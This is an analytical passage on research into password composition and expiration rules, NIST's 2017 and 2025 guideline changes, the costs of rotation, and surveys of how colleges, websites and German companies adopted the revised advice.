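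Inglesant and Sasse thought the freedom to make small edits clearly explained the difference. That freedom probably explains some of the difference, but 12 of the company's 17 participants worked in its security team, and the company had single sign-on, which lets people open most systems with one login. Its lenient rule also didn't produce good passwords, since at least three of the five participants from outside the security team described very weak ones, such as an object on the desk followed by a number.

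The risk of writing down a password depends on the attacker, since a colleague can read a diary in a desk drawer but somebody guessing from another country can't. Most of the people who wrote passwords down told Inglesant and Sasse that they kept them somewhere they considered safe.

Users at the university who forgot a password had to call or visit the help desk, then wait up to two hours for the new password to work on every system. One participant kept ignoring reminders to change their password because they were "too busy to risk forgetting".

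Hardly anyone changed a password voluntarily. The diaries covered 144 different passwords, and the organizations enforced changes to 40 of them. Participants changed only ten of the others more than once a year, including five that they had forgotten. Rotation rules therefore caused changes that people would not otherwise have made.

### What NIST learned from federal employees

NIST's own researchers ran a much larger survey while the old guideline was still in force. They questioned staff of the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, between June 2010 and June 2011 (Choong, Theofanos and Liu, 2014, *United States Federal Employees' Password Management Behaviors*). The first invitations contained a link and asked about passwords, so several employees reported them to the security office as phishing. After that, managers announced the survey in advance.

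4,573 people took part, about 12% of the department. They had an average of nine work accounts. About 57% thought the required passwords were too long, and 51% thought they were too complex. More than 70% wanted to keep a password for longer than 90 days, and 35% chose the longest option on the form, 181 days or more. Participation was voluntary, so people annoyed by passwords may have been more likely to answer.

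When creating a password for frequent use, 81% of respondents considered it very important that it be easy to remember. Only 31% said the same about strength, the lowest share for any of the five considerations listed. One employee said the requirements made passwords so hard to remember that they worried more about being able to log in than about being cracked. The three most common ways of producing a new password were making a minor change to the old one, using one from another account, and recycling an earlier one. More than 80% kept a record of their passwords, although this figure includes people who used password managers, which are a safe way to do it.

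Employees who thought the requirements were about right were roughly half as likely to leave a password on paper in plain view as those who found them burdensome. Choong and colleagues took this as a reason to study how to promote positive attitudes to security. But a survey can't show that the attitude came first. Someone with 20 accounts has more reason to resent the rules and more passwords to write down, and respondents with more passwords reported worse login problems. If the number of passwords is the cause, single sign-on would help more than persuasion. Almost 40% of those who described their ideal login asked for single sign-on.

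*Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014) asked 25 NIST employees to record every time they had to prove their identity over 24 hours, and they averaged 23 times each. Participants complained particularly about computers that locked themselves after 15 minutes. Some had given up optional work from home because logging in was too much trouble, a loss that help-desk records would not show. Composition and rotation rules account for only part of this burden, because people would still have to log in just as often without them.

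The wording of the rules also caused trouble. In *Clear, unambiguous password policies*, Steves, Killourhy and Theofanos (2011) collected 41 written policies, 22 of them from federal agencies and departments, and no two contained the same set of requirements. One agency wanted "a combination of letters, numbers, and at least one special character". Different readers took this to mean at least one of each, two letters and two numbers plus a symbol, or only the symbol. The researchers couldn't agree on what such statements meant, so an employee with nine accounts was unlikely to work it out.

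Choong and Theofanos later became two of the twelve authors of NIST's 2017 password guideline. Burr was another.

### Whether expiration made passwords weaker

Adams and Sasse's interviewees said that frequent changes led them to choose worse passwords. Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2018), in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, tested that claim with two surveys of American workers on Mechanical Turk. The first covered people's main workplace password, and the second, taken by different people, covered how important they thought various precautions were. The researchers analyzed 356 responses to the first and 339 to the second.

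In the first survey, 67% said that they had made their latest password by modifying the one before. The most common edit was to capitalize a letter (30%), followed by raising a character by one, as from `dance#7` to `dance#8` (17%). Habib and colleagues estimated that only 24% had created a completely new password. The reported figure was 39%, but many of these people had also ticked one of the modifications. A 2010 survey by Shay and others, at a university that had moved to stricter rules, had a similar result. Habib and colleagues report that 30% of its respondents created an entirely new password when the university made them change, and 19% had trouble recalling it.

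Like the North Carolina records, these answers support the criticism that an intruder can often work out the new password from the old one. They don't support the stronger claim that each change leaves people with a weaker password. 66% thought their new password was about as strong as the old one and 25% thought it was stronger, so at most 9% could have thought it was weaker. Only 10% had reused a password from another account. People whose passwords expired more often did not report more reuse, more lockouts or different ways of making the next password. Habib and colleagues concluded that expiration had neither the harms critics feared nor the benefits supporters hoped for.

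However, people are poor judges of password strength. Workers who had capitalized a letter were more likely to think their new password was stronger, although capitals in the RockYou passwords were so predictable that they added only about one bit. The workers may also have misremembered what they did, and their latest change wasn't always forced. Only about a quarter of the 356 had a main password that never expired, so the comparison between people with and without a rotation rule could easily have missed a modest difference.

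Comparing successive passwords would also miss people who choose weak ones from the start because they expect to change them. They would truthfully answer "about the same". Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out this behavior either.

In the first survey, 82% agreed that frequent password expiration made a break-in less likely, and people without a rotation rule were about as likely to agree as people with one. Of the 260 participants who had to change their main password, only ten thought passwords should never expire. The others tended to recommend whatever period their own employer had chosen. One wrote, "It's the standard we use and it works well." But when the second survey asked people to rate four precautions, they rated periodic changes lowest, behind complexity, safe storage and avoiding reuse.

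Habib and colleagues reasonably infer that people absorb security advice when their IT department repeats it often enough, so the 82% is poor evidence that the advice works. Employees never learn whether a password change shut out an unnoticed intruder or whether the intruder guessed the next password.

Habib and colleagues describe the Commerce employees as similarly content, saying that only 10% of them recommended less frequent changes. That figure comes from an open-ended question about the ideal login. When Choong and colleagues asked directly how long a password should last, more than 70% chose a period longer than 90 days. The Commerce employees also had more work accounts than the Mechanical Turk workers, with an average of nine compared to three or four.

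### Counting everybody's time

In 2009 Cormac Herley argued that people who ignore security advice may be acting rationally. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it, but only those an attacker would otherwise have harmed benefit. If the total time is worth more than the losses prevented, users are better off rejecting the advice. In Inglesant and Sasse's summary of the argument, the effort is immediate and certain, while the losses are uncertain and may be small.

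Even advice that works perfectly can take more time than it saves. Suppose a precaution takes each user one hour a year and prevents an attack that would otherwise hit one user in 100 each year and take ten hours of the victim's time. Among 100 users, the precaution takes 100 hours to save ten. A security expert who considers only the victim will recommend it because one hour is less than ten, overlooking the hour that each of the other 99 users spends.

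Inglesant and Sasse accepted much of this for online shoppers but not for employees. A leak of student records can harm a university far more than the person whose password let the attacker in, so a weak password may be sensible for the employee but bad for the employer. Many of the Commerce employees saw little at stake. When asked what would happen if someone got hold of their work passwords, about 35% said that nothing or something minor would happen, or that they didn't know. Inglesant and Sasse also rejected the idea that the employer gets all the benefit while staff bear the burden, because the employer loses work and goodwill when staff lose time to passwords.

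An employer can therefore estimate how much time its own password changes take. The numbers in this example are assumptions, not measurements. An organization has 10,000 people, who each change one password four times a year. Each change takes six minutes, including thinking of the password and entering it on a phone. One change in 20 leads to a help-desk call, which takes 20 minutes of the employee's time and ten minutes of the help desk's.

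| Item | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Changing passwords | 40,000 changes × 6 minutes | 4,000 |
| Employees' time on calls | 2,000 calls × 20 minutes | 667 |
| Help desk's time on calls | 2,000 calls × 10 minutes | 333 |
| Total | | 5,000 |

That is half an hour per employee, or nearly three full-time jobs across the organization. At $50 an hour, it costs $250,000 a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If every caller lost two hours, as could happen at Inglesant and Sasse's university, the total would rise to about 8,300 hours. The number of passwords matters even more. The Commerce employees' estimates imply that replacing all their passwords once took an average of 28.4 minutes for the ones they used often and 23.5 minutes for the rest. Four rounds a year come to about 3.5 hours per person, which for 10,000 people is some 35,000 hours, or about $1.7 million.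 This assumes that every password expires every 90 days and that people remember accurately how long they spent. (Choong and colleagues discarded estimates of more than 16 hours for a single password.)

Choong and colleagues' better-known figure is 12.4 hours a year. They presented it as the worst case, in which every password takes as long as the slowest one the employee could remember. Habib and colleagues repeat it as the time employees spent.

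Whether $250,000 a year is too much depends on what the rule prevents. Rotation would pay for itself by preventing five $50,000 break-ins a year or one $5 million disaster every 20 years. Either is conceivable for an organization of this size. Employees can estimate the minutes they spend on passwords but not how many intruders a password change has locked out, and the surveys didn't count break-ins.

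## Why official guidance changed only in 2017

By the end of 2010, critics of password rules had evidence to support them. Adams and Sasse had warned about frequent password changes in 1999. In 2010, Weir and colleagues tested NIST's entropy estimates against the RockYou passwords, and Zhang and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could work out a new password from an old one. NIST revised SP 800-63 in 2011 and again in 2013 but kept the estimates both times. It advised against composition and rotation rules only in June 2017, and did not prohibit them until July 2025.

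### What NIST changed in 2011 and 2013

The 2011 revision simplified the guidelines "for password entropy and throttling" (limiting login attempts), according to Burr and colleagues in the 2013 text. Agencies could now look up the requirements in a table. A Level 2 service that relied on a password alone had to require passwords of at least eight characters, allow no more than 100 failed attempts in any 30 days, and use either a dictionary check or a composition rule.

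Under the 2013 table, an agency that ran a dictionary check could conform without a composition rule. The table also set no maximum lifetime for passwords. It therefore required neither of the rules that NIST advised against in 2017, although a composition rule still counted as a safeguard.

Burr and colleagues called the 2013 revision a "limited update" and made substantive changes only to the section on checking people's identities before issuing credentials, partly to let agencies make more use of professional credentials and rely less on postal mail. In the appendix on password strength, they kept the bits per character and the 6-bit bonus. They also repeated that it would be better to work from a large body of real passwords, "but we have no such resource", although the RockYou passwords had by then been public for more than three years.

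The international code of practice was no quicker to change. Like the 2005 code it succeeded, ISO/IEC 27002:2013 advised organizations to enforce regular password changes but did not say how often.

### Britain and the Federal Trade Commission

The British government changed its advice first. In 2015 GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, advised organizations to stop forcing regular changes and to ask for a new password only when they suspected a compromise. Ciaran Martin, who later headed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared following the older policies to memorizing a new 600-digit number every month. According to the blog Bentham's Gaze, the British guidance drew on work with a research institute that Sasse led, and NIST issued largely the same advice two years later. The blog comes from Sasse's own university, which has an interest in that account.

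In March 2016 Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, published a post on the agency's website called *Time to rethink mandatory password changes*. Cranor, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, had worked on the university's experiments with composition rules. Her case against rotation relied on the North Carolina records and on Chiasson and van Oorschot's calculation. The post was not binding, but it put the academic evidence on a federal website more than a year before NIST acted.

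### From SHOULD NOT to SHALL NOT

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) was the first version of SP 800-63 to advise against the rules. Its guidance on composition is that "Verifiers SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules", where a verifier is the system that checks the password and "other" means apart from a blocklist. Its guidance on rotation is that "Verifiers SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)."

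The recommendation became a requirement eight years later, when Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Digital Identity Guidelines* that verifiers "SHALL NOT impose other composition rules" and "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". An agency that kept a 90-day rule in 2018 was declining a recommendation, but an agency that keeps one now cannot claim to conform to the guidelines.

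| Requirement for user-chosen passwords | 2013, Level 2 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 8 characters | 8 characters | 15, or 8 alongside a second factor |
| Composition rule | Acceptable in place of a dictionary check | SHOULD NOT | SHALL NOT |
| Blocklist | Acceptable in place of a composition rule | SHALL | SHALL |
| Limit on failed attempts | 100 in any 30 days | SHALL | SHALL |
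| Periodic change | No maximum lifetime set | SHOULD NOT | SHALL NOT |

NIST removed the passage of time as a reason for changing a password, but in both the 2017 and the 2025 texts, a verifier SHALL force a change if there is evidence that an attacker has compromised the password.

The 2025 text also made the blocklist rules more precise. A system has to compare the whole password with the list, not parts of it, which excludes the kind of blocklist that led 26% of participants to quit one of Tan and colleagues' experiments. Temoshok and colleagues also advise against very large lists, because the limit on login attempts already stops an online attacker from trying many of the listed passwords.

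William Burr is one of the 2017 guideline's 12 named authors, with a consulting company as his listed affiliation. The guideline appeared two months before the interview in which he expressed regret about his earlier advice, so by then he had already helped to replace that advice.

Grassi and colleagues explained in an appendix why they dropped composition rules. They wrote that studies of leaked passwords had shown the benefit was "not nearly as significant as initially thought", while the burden on users was severe. This is more careful than the popular claim that composition rules made every password weaker, but they used the evidence more loosely. They cited Weir and colleagues for the finding that people respond predictably to composition rules, but most of the RockYou users whose passwords that study analysed had probably not been under such a rule. Shay and colleagues' 2014 experiment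 would have been better support. Grassi and colleagues also cited Kelley and colleagues on the importance of length, but did not mention that the same experiment had found that a composition rule made eight-character passwords harder to guess.

They gave no such explanation for dropping rotation, which the appendix doesn't mention. Their reference list includes no work on password expiration, not even the two studies that Cranor had relied on the year before.

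NIST's *Change Log*, an appendix to the 2025 text, also does not explain why the wording changed from SHOULD NOT to SHALL NOT. It lists the longer minimum length but not this change. The log is only an overview, so the omission may mean little.

### Dropping expiration without lowering protection

Microsoft explained its decision on rotation more fully than NIST had. In May 2019 it removed the 60-day password expiration from its recommended security settings for Windows 10. It argued that expiration helps only when someone has stolen a password without the organization noticing. If nobody has stolen the password, changing it achieves nothing, and if the organization knows about a theft, it should act at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled change.

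Microsoft still thought organizations needed as much protection as before. It kept its settings for minimum length and complexity, so it was still recommending a composition rule two years after NIST had advised against such rules. It also strongly recommended lists of banned passwords and *multi-factor authentication*, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. It left these out of the baseline only because they could not be expressed as Windows settings.

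In 2020, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) revised its catalogue of security measures to say that organizations should avoid purely time-based password changes but must take measures to detect compromised passwords. It said that organizations unable to do this should consider keeping periodic changes despite their drawbacks.

The BSI's condition fits the evidence better than NIST's unconditional wording. In Zhang and colleagues' data, an intruder who had an old password and only ten guesses at the new one failed in 82% of accounts. An organization that can't detect intruders therefore loses some protection when it abolishes rotation, though nobody has measured how much. NIST's rule requires a system to act on evidence of compromise but doesn't require anyone to look for it.

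The cautious view is weaker for composition rules. Monitoring and second factors protect an account whether or not its password contains a symbol, and a blocklist directly replaces most of the protection a composition rule gives against guessing at the login page. An organization that replaced its composition rule with a large blocklist would have lost a little password strength according to Kelley and colleagues' figures, but gained some according to Tan and colleagues'.

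### Missing data

None of these documents gives a reason for the delay. NIST's publications and their dates are on record, but the explanations for the delay are inferences.

The best-documented explanation is a lack of data, at least for the early years. Burr and colleagues complained of it in the appendix from 2004 onward, and Burr later said that NIST's own administrators had refused to let him see their users' passwords.

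The explanation that NIST lacked data is much less convincing after 2010. The RockYou list was not quite what NIST had asked for, which was passwords "selected under different composition rules", but in 2012 Kelley and colleagues published results for passwords created under seven policies. Those results did not support abolishing composition rules for short passwords. A careful reader in 2013 would have had good reason to discard the entropy estimates and prefer longer passwords, but not to conclude that composition rules were useless. NIST was therefore less late in dropping composition rules than its critics suggest.

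The most important data on rotation would have been a comparison of break-ins at organizations with and without the rule. Nobody had made that comparison by 2017, when NIST advised against rotation anyway, so NIST can't have been waiting for it.

In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) explain why organizations seldom learn from experience that their rules are too strict. An organization whose rules are too weak may see accounts broken into, but one whose rules are strong enough sees no break-ins and can't tell whether its rules are just right or far stricter than necessary. If the system stores passwords properly, keeping only salted hashes, administrators also can't check whether the users whose accounts were broken into had weaker passwords than everyone else.

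Even a successful guess is hard to recognize. An attacker might try one password on each of a million accounts, leaving a single failed login on most of them. When a victim complains, the organization may not be able to tell whether the cause was guessing, phishing or a keystroke logger. Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, based this on reasoning rather than measurement, but it explains how a rule could stay in force for decades without anyone learning whether it worked.

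### Slow revision cycles

NIST issued versions of SP 800-63 in 2004, 2011, 2013, 2017 and 2025. Because the gaps between versions were as long as eight years, a finding that just missed one revision could be left out of the guidance for years. Weir and colleagues published in 2010, and the 2011 revision may have been too far along to incorporate their findings.

That explanation doesn't account for the 2013 revision. NIST was already revising the document, and Burr and colleagues chose to limit the substantive changes to identity checks. Their choice shows that password strength was not a priority that year, but it doesn't show why.

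The revision schedule also doesn't explain why NIST took eight years to change SHOULD NOT to SHALL NOT. NIST corrected the 2017 text in December 2017 and March 2020, and some of the corrections were substantive, but none of the listed corrections affected the password rules.

### Who bears the cost

People who write password rules may have little reason to relax them if the time and annoyance of following them fall on others. Florêncio and Herley looked for evidence of this in the rules of 75 American websites, chosen from categories that included the busiest sites, major banks and brokerages, large universities and government agencies. They opened accounts where they could to find out what a site would accept, and otherwise used its published policy.

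Florêncio and Herley scored each policy with the entropy formula for random passwords, using the minimum length and the smallest character set that would satisfy the policy. A site that accepts six digits scores 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits. One that requires eight characters including capitals, lower-case letters and digits scores 8 × log₂ 62, or 47.6 bits. They recognized that this is a crude measure of resistance to guessing. It is a better measure of how demanding the rules are.

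The sites with the most to lose did not have the strictest password rules, so risk did not explain how strict the rules were. Facebook, with 400 million users, and Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion, both accepted six-digit passwords. PayPal attracted more phishing than any other company on the list, but its rules scored 26.6 bits, while those of the federal jobs site USAJobs scored 52.7. Liability did not explain the difference either, since American banks have to cover most losses from unauthorized transfers and still had fairly lenient rules.

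Lenient rules were instead associated with competition for users. The median score was 19.9 bits for sites that carried advertising and 41.4 for those that didn't. It was 19.9 where users could easily go elsewhere and 41.5 where they couldn't. Sites that advertised themselves on Google had a median of 28.8 bits, compared with 41.4 for those that didn't, excluding the busiest sites, which have no need to advertise there. Florêncio and Herley concluded that sites with strict rules were "better insulated from the consequences of poor usability". A shop loses a sale when a customer can't log in, but a university doesn't lose a student who can't log in to its website.

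Their list shows an even sharper division on rotation. Fourteen of the sites made passwords expire, and all 14 belonged to universities or government bodies. No bank, shop or social network on the list had a rotation rule. (Only one of the 14, the Internal Revenue Service, used 90 days.)

Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer (2017), in *A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild*, repeated the study with data from January 2016. They used 70 of the original sites and added 67 German ones. The table gives their medians in bits. (Their figures for 2010 differ very slightly from the originals.)

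| Sites | US, 2010 | US, 2016 | Germany, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.7 | 41.4 | 26.6 |
| With advertising | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| Without advertising | 41.1 | 47.6 | 26.6 |
| Users can go elsewhere | 19.9 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Users cannot go elsewhere | 41.6 | 47.6 | 31.0 |
| Banks | 31.0 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Universities | 41.7 | 47.6 | 30.8 |
| Government | 47.6 | 52.7 | 47.6 |

The American sites became stricter while evidence against composition rules was accumulating. Between 2010 and 2016, 37 sites tightened their policies, 8 relaxed them and 25 left them unchanged. The median for sites with advertising did not change.

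Only some of the original pattern held up. In the American sample, requirements were still significantly weaker at sites that showed ads and sites whose users had a choice, but whether a site advertised itself no longer made a clear difference. In the German sample, only users' choice did. Choice is therefore the most reliable of the three factors, and also the one closest to the explanation about who bears the burden.

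Both studies have serious limits. Florêncio and Herley described a strong inverse correlation but reported medians and charts, not correlation coefficients. Arizona State University was the only university or government body on their list that carried advertising, so comparing sites with and without advertising partly meant comparing companies with public institutions. Florêncio and Herley suggest that public institutions may have been stricter for another reason, such as pressure to follow NIST or Defense Department guidelines. They also had to rely on published policies for most agencies and every university except the University of Phoenix, and a published policy may be stricter than what the system enforces. USAJobs doesn't fit their pattern, since it had one of the strictest policies even though they classed its users as having a choice.

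Lenient sites may also have had other defences. The median for German banks was only 16.6 bits, but customers also needed a one-time code to move money. A local bank told Mayer and colleagues that strict lockouts and secure data centres made strong password requirements unnecessary. The low scores of banks and PayPal therefore show that a well-defended company can manage with simple passwords, but a university without fraud detection might not manage as well.

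These studies are about organizations that run websites, so applying them to NIST takes a further inference. Two details make that inference more plausible. According to Bentham's Gaze, accountants at the telecommunications company BT, not its security administrators, asked for Sasse's 1999 research because the help desk's password costs were tripling every year. And at NIST, the 2013 guideline has seven authors, none credited for usability, while the 2017 guideline has a separate group of three usability authors. Two of the three had measured the burden of passwords on users by surveying Commerce Department employees, though nothing on record shows that they brought about the change.

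### Blame for relaxing a rule

Suppose a security manager drops a 90-day rule, and a year later an intruder gets in with a password stolen seven months earlier. Investigators will notice that the manager dropped the rule. If the manager keeps the rule, nobody will investigate the hours employees spend changing passwords. A cautious manager might therefore keep the rule even if convinced it did more harm than good.

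A company may respond to an attack by tightening password rules that have little to do with it, as RockYou did after its breach. The attacker got in through a flaw in the website and took passwords stored in readable form, so a complex password was no safer than `123456`. RockYou nevertheless raised its minimum from five characters to eight and began to require at least two character types. Florêncio and Herley also describe a more sensible response by Twitter. After an attacker guessed passwords at its login page, Twitter banned 370 of the most common ones and added no composition rule.

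To test more generally whether breaches led to stricter rules, Mayer and colleagues searched the web for reports of password breaches at the 70 American sites since the original study.

| | Tightened | Unchanged | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach reported | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| No breach reported | 24 | 19 | 7 |

Of the sites with a reported breach, 65% had tightened their rules, compared with 48% of the others. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.415). Mayer and colleagues rejected the idea that breaches affect the rules, but 70 sites are too few to settle that, and the web searches would have missed any breach a company kept secret. The test also can't detect a manager who keeps a strict rule for fear of a future breach.

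Nobody has produced minutes or a memo, from NIST or anywhere else, in which an official declined to relax a password rule for fear of blame. There is better evidence for a milder problem, in which an organization is penalized for relaxing a rule even if nothing goes wrong. When Microsoft dropped password expiration from its baseline in 2019, it pointed out that auditors often counted how many of an organization's settings differed from that baseline. An organization with excellent defences and no expiration would have lost marks in such an audit under a 60-day recommendation. Microsoft therefore removed the setting instead of recommending a longer period, so that organizations could choose any period, or none, without contradicting its advice.

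## Whether organizations followed the revised guidance

Eight years after NIST advised against composition and rotation rules, many North American colleges still had both. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* covers the online policies of 135 colleges and universities in the United States and Canada. Researchers last checked the policies in May 2025, two months before NIST prohibited both kinds of rule.

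| Policy | Required for everyone | Required for some users | Recommended only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation rule | 36 (27%) | 14 (10%) | 18 (13%) |
| Composition rule | 62 (46%) | 14 (10%) | 18 (13%) |
| Multi-factor authentication | 95 (70%) | 15 (11%) | 5 (4%) |

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill was one of the 36 colleges that made everyone change passwords, even though its own records had shown how easily an attacker could work out a user's next password from the previous one.

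Most of these rules were less strict than a 90-day limit. Of the 68 colleges that required or recommended regular changes, 32 set the interval at one year, as Brand and Makey had in 1985, and only six set it at 90 days for everyone. A few allowed longer intervals for people who used a second factor.

The researchers called these policies noncompliant, which is too strong, because NIST's guideline doesn't bind colleges and its wording in May 2025 was still only SHOULD NOT. At least one college knowingly declined the advice. In a published explanation, it acknowledged that experts no longer recommended password changes, but said it was introducing them, at an interval longer than 90 days, to limit attackers' use of compromised accounts.

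The sample came from the top of the *U.S. News* rankings, so it is weak evidence about ordinary colleges. The researchers also relied on the rules colleges published, which may differ from what their systems enforce. To check, they wrote to 100 IT departments and got four useful replies, all consistent with their data.

### Websites

Anyone can test a website's composition rule by trying to open an account. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) examined 120 of the most popular sites and found that 45% required particular character types. Only 13% followed all the practices drawn from earlier studies, including blocklists and strength requirements.

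The sites did worse on blocklists than on composition rules. According to Princeton University's summary of the study, 71 of the 120 sites accepted all 40 very common passwords tested, and another 19 blocked fewer than half of them. NIST's guideline had required a blocklist since 2017.

Alroomi and Li automated the test in *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023). Their program looks for a site's registration form and tries passwords until the site accepts one, then changes one feature of that password at a time. If a site accepts `Mx7-cS4@`, the program can try `MX7-CS4@`, which has no lower-case letters. A rejection means the site requires at least one. The full procedure takes 19 to 105 attempts per site, with at least half an hour between attempts.

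In December 2021, Alroomi and Li ran the program on a list of the million most popular sites. It found registration pages on about 141,000 of them and worked out the policies of 20,119. Composition rules were much rarer than in Lee and colleagues' sample. About 18% of the sites required a digit and 14% a symbol.

Popularity explains some of the difference. About 29% of the sites that the program tested in the top 10,000 required a digit. The program also failed on many sites with complicated registration, such as those that verify an email address or phone number first, and these may have stricter rules.

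A site without a composition rule hasn't necessarily followed NIST. The most common policy, at 8.3% of sites, was to accept any password, even a single character. Only 12% of sites rejected a common leaked password. Many owners had probably never chosen a policy, because the software came with one. About 38% of sites had a five-character minimum, and when Alroomi and Li checked 500 of these, 85% ran on Shopify, an online shop platform with a default minimum of five.

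Alroomi and Li also compared the policies with published guidelines. About 31% of sites met NIST's 2017 recommendations, but only 1.8% met that year's requirements. More sites (42%) met the lower level of the 2004 guideline, which Alroomi and Li took as a sign of how long old recommendations last. But that level required much less, so a site could meet it by accident. They acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a site's owner had chosen to follow any guideline.

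Neither website study measured rotation, because opening an account doesn't show whether its password will expire three months later. Few of the sites may have required rotation anyway, since only universities and government bodies did in Florêncio and Herley's 2010 sample. Registration tests also miss the logins that employers give their staff, which researchers can study only by reading internal policies or asking the people who run them.

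### German companies before and after the change

Germany offers the best before-and-after comparison because researchers surveyed companies there a few months before the BSI dropped its advice to change passwords regularly. *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number* (Gerlitz, Häring and Smith, 2021) reports the 2019 survey, which asked 83 companies how their employees logged in and obtained 64 password policies. Many policies required several character types and regular changes, often in line with the BSI's advice at the time. The most common combination was eight characters, three character types and a password change every 90 days.

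*Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) repeated the survey in 2020, 2022 and 2023. To keep the samples similar, it compared only people who reached the survey through the BSI's newsletter and whose companies gave employees a central account.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 80 |
| Described a rotation rule | 72.2% | 35.0% |
| Described a 90-day limit | 33.3% | 6.2% |
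| Said they had no rotation rule | 1.9% | 22.5% |
| Required a second factor | 22.2% | 51.2% |

The figures on rotation come from an open question asking respondents to describe their password policy. In 2023 the survey also asked about expiration directly, which raised that year's share with a rotation rule to 45%, because some people had forgotten to mention theirs. In their conclusion, Gerlitz and colleagues compare that 45% with the 72.2% from 2019, which understates the change. On the open question alone, the share fell by half. The true figure for 2019 was probably above 72.2% as well, since people presumably forgot then too.

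Composition rules hardly changed, and slightly more companies required all four character types in 2023 than in 2019. The BSI had not told companies to drop these rules, and its detailed advice still suggested passwords of 8 to 12 characters with four types, or 20 to 25 characters with two.

So German companies moved away from the rule that the BSI had dropped and kept the one it still recommended. This suggests that official advice made a difference, but Microsoft had also dropped expiration from its baseline in 2019 while keeping complexity, and the survey can't separate the two influences. The survey also sampled different people each year, all of them readers of a government security newsletter, who should hear about new advice sooner than most. Yet a quarter of the respondents in late 2020 didn't know that the BSI had changed its recommendations around February of that year.

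### Why administrators kept the old rules

Lee and colleagues didn't ask websites for their reasons, but they offered some guesses in Princeton University's *Call to research*, including that sites must pass security audits based on outdated practices. For *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*, Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues interviewed 11 American administrators between November 2021 and April 2022. The administrators could describe how decisions get made, though 11 people are too few to show how common a reason is.

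Seven of the 11 still made passwords expire, and six of the seven believed this improved security. One gave the familiar argument that a forced change might shut out someone who has captured a password. The German answers were similar. Of the 36 people who explained in 2023 why their companies kept expiration, 17 mentioned security, though about half of those said only that expiration helped.

Six of the American administrators had chosen 90 days and said they had taken the figure from existing standards such as NIST's old guideline. The mistaken belief that the limit came from NIST had apparently become a reason for keeping it.

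Three administrators said their composition rules followed their software's defaults, which in one case required all four character types. Software limitations also explain some missing blocklists, since two administrators said they would have added more password checks if their software had supported them.

Some companies rotated passwords because of old systems. One German company couldn't accept passwords longer than eight characters and kept rotation to compensate. Another used expiration to get rid of passwords stored with an outdated hash. Gerlitz and colleagues point out that rotation is a poor substitute for replacing such a system. But an administrator who can't afford a replacement may have no other option.

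Rotation is also a convenient way to introduce other rules. An organization that adopts a blocklist can't check existing passwords against it from their salted hashes, so it has to wait until users next type or change them. Five of the American administrators said they would consider letting old passwords disappear gradually, and one explained that expiration would make everyone comply after a while. An organization that abolishes rotation before adding a new rule needs another way to replace old passwords, such as a single forced change.

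Auditors also influenced password rules. One administrator's system prevented users from reusing their last four passwords, but auditors reported that the requirement was five. The security team told the director, who had the administrator's team fix it. At another organization, an administrator who wanted to adopt NIST's newer advice expected to need a formal exception before departing from what management had asked for. In both accounts, the stricter setting was easier to get approved. A German respondent whose company was already getting rid of expiration wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced."

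### Rules that still apply, and what to do when they conflict

Some organizations keep a rule because somebody else demands it. In the 2023 German survey, five respondents cited official requirements, including one for handling classified data, and three cited customers. Four said the demand came from their chief executive or internal policies, in one case against the advice of the company's security department. Gerlitz and colleagues also report that participants named the payment card standard, PCI DSS, as a reason for regular password changes.

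These are respondents' accounts of the rules, and they can be wrong. One respondent still thought the BSI recommended password expiration. A company that receives such a demand should therefore check its current wording and scope before applying it to everyone.

Until July 2025, an American organization with a customer that insisted on 90-day password changes could apply that rule to every account and still conform to NIST's guideline. It can no longer apply the rule to any account that must conform to the guideline's current text.

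An organization can still meet both requirements if they cover different accounts. Sahin and colleagues interviewed an administrator at a large organization in the legal sector that already did this. Its least sensitive systems required only a minimum password length, while systems for clients with outside compliance requirements also required a mix of characters. Sahin and colleagues noticed the odd result that the less sensitive clients had the composition policy closer to NIST's advice.

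A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees. A federal contract requires it to follow NIST's 2025 text on the system it uses for government work. A commercial customer requires anyone who can open that customer's records to use a password with mixed characters and change it every 90 days. Forty employees need to open those records.

| | Federal system | Customer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Who has an account | Staff on the federal contract | 40 employees |
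| Composition rule | None | As the customer requires |
| Password changes | Only after evidence of compromise | Every 90 days |
| Blocklist | Yes | Yes |

The company gives the 40 employees a separate login for the customer's records and changes nothing for everyone else. Applying the customer's rule to all 2,000 employees would have required about 8,000 password changes a year instead of 160, and broken the federal contract. Anyone who works on both systems has to remember two passwords, which is inconvenient but affects at most 40 people.

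Separate logins don't help if one account has to open both systems, because no password policy can both require and forbid a change every 90 days. The company would have to persuade the customer to accept something else, such as a hardware token instead of a password. Two of the German companies surveyed in 2023 had stopped using passwords for employee accounts altogether.

### How fast the change came

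Password rotation in Germany fell by half in about three years, which was quick for computer security. For comparison, Gerlitz and colleagues describe the spread of HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. In 2015, when a web standards body urged sites to adopt it, about 32% of the pages that Firefox users visited supported it. By 2022, nearly 80% of web servers did. The two percentages measure different things, but the change took seven years, even though a new service had begun giving sites the certificates they needed for free.

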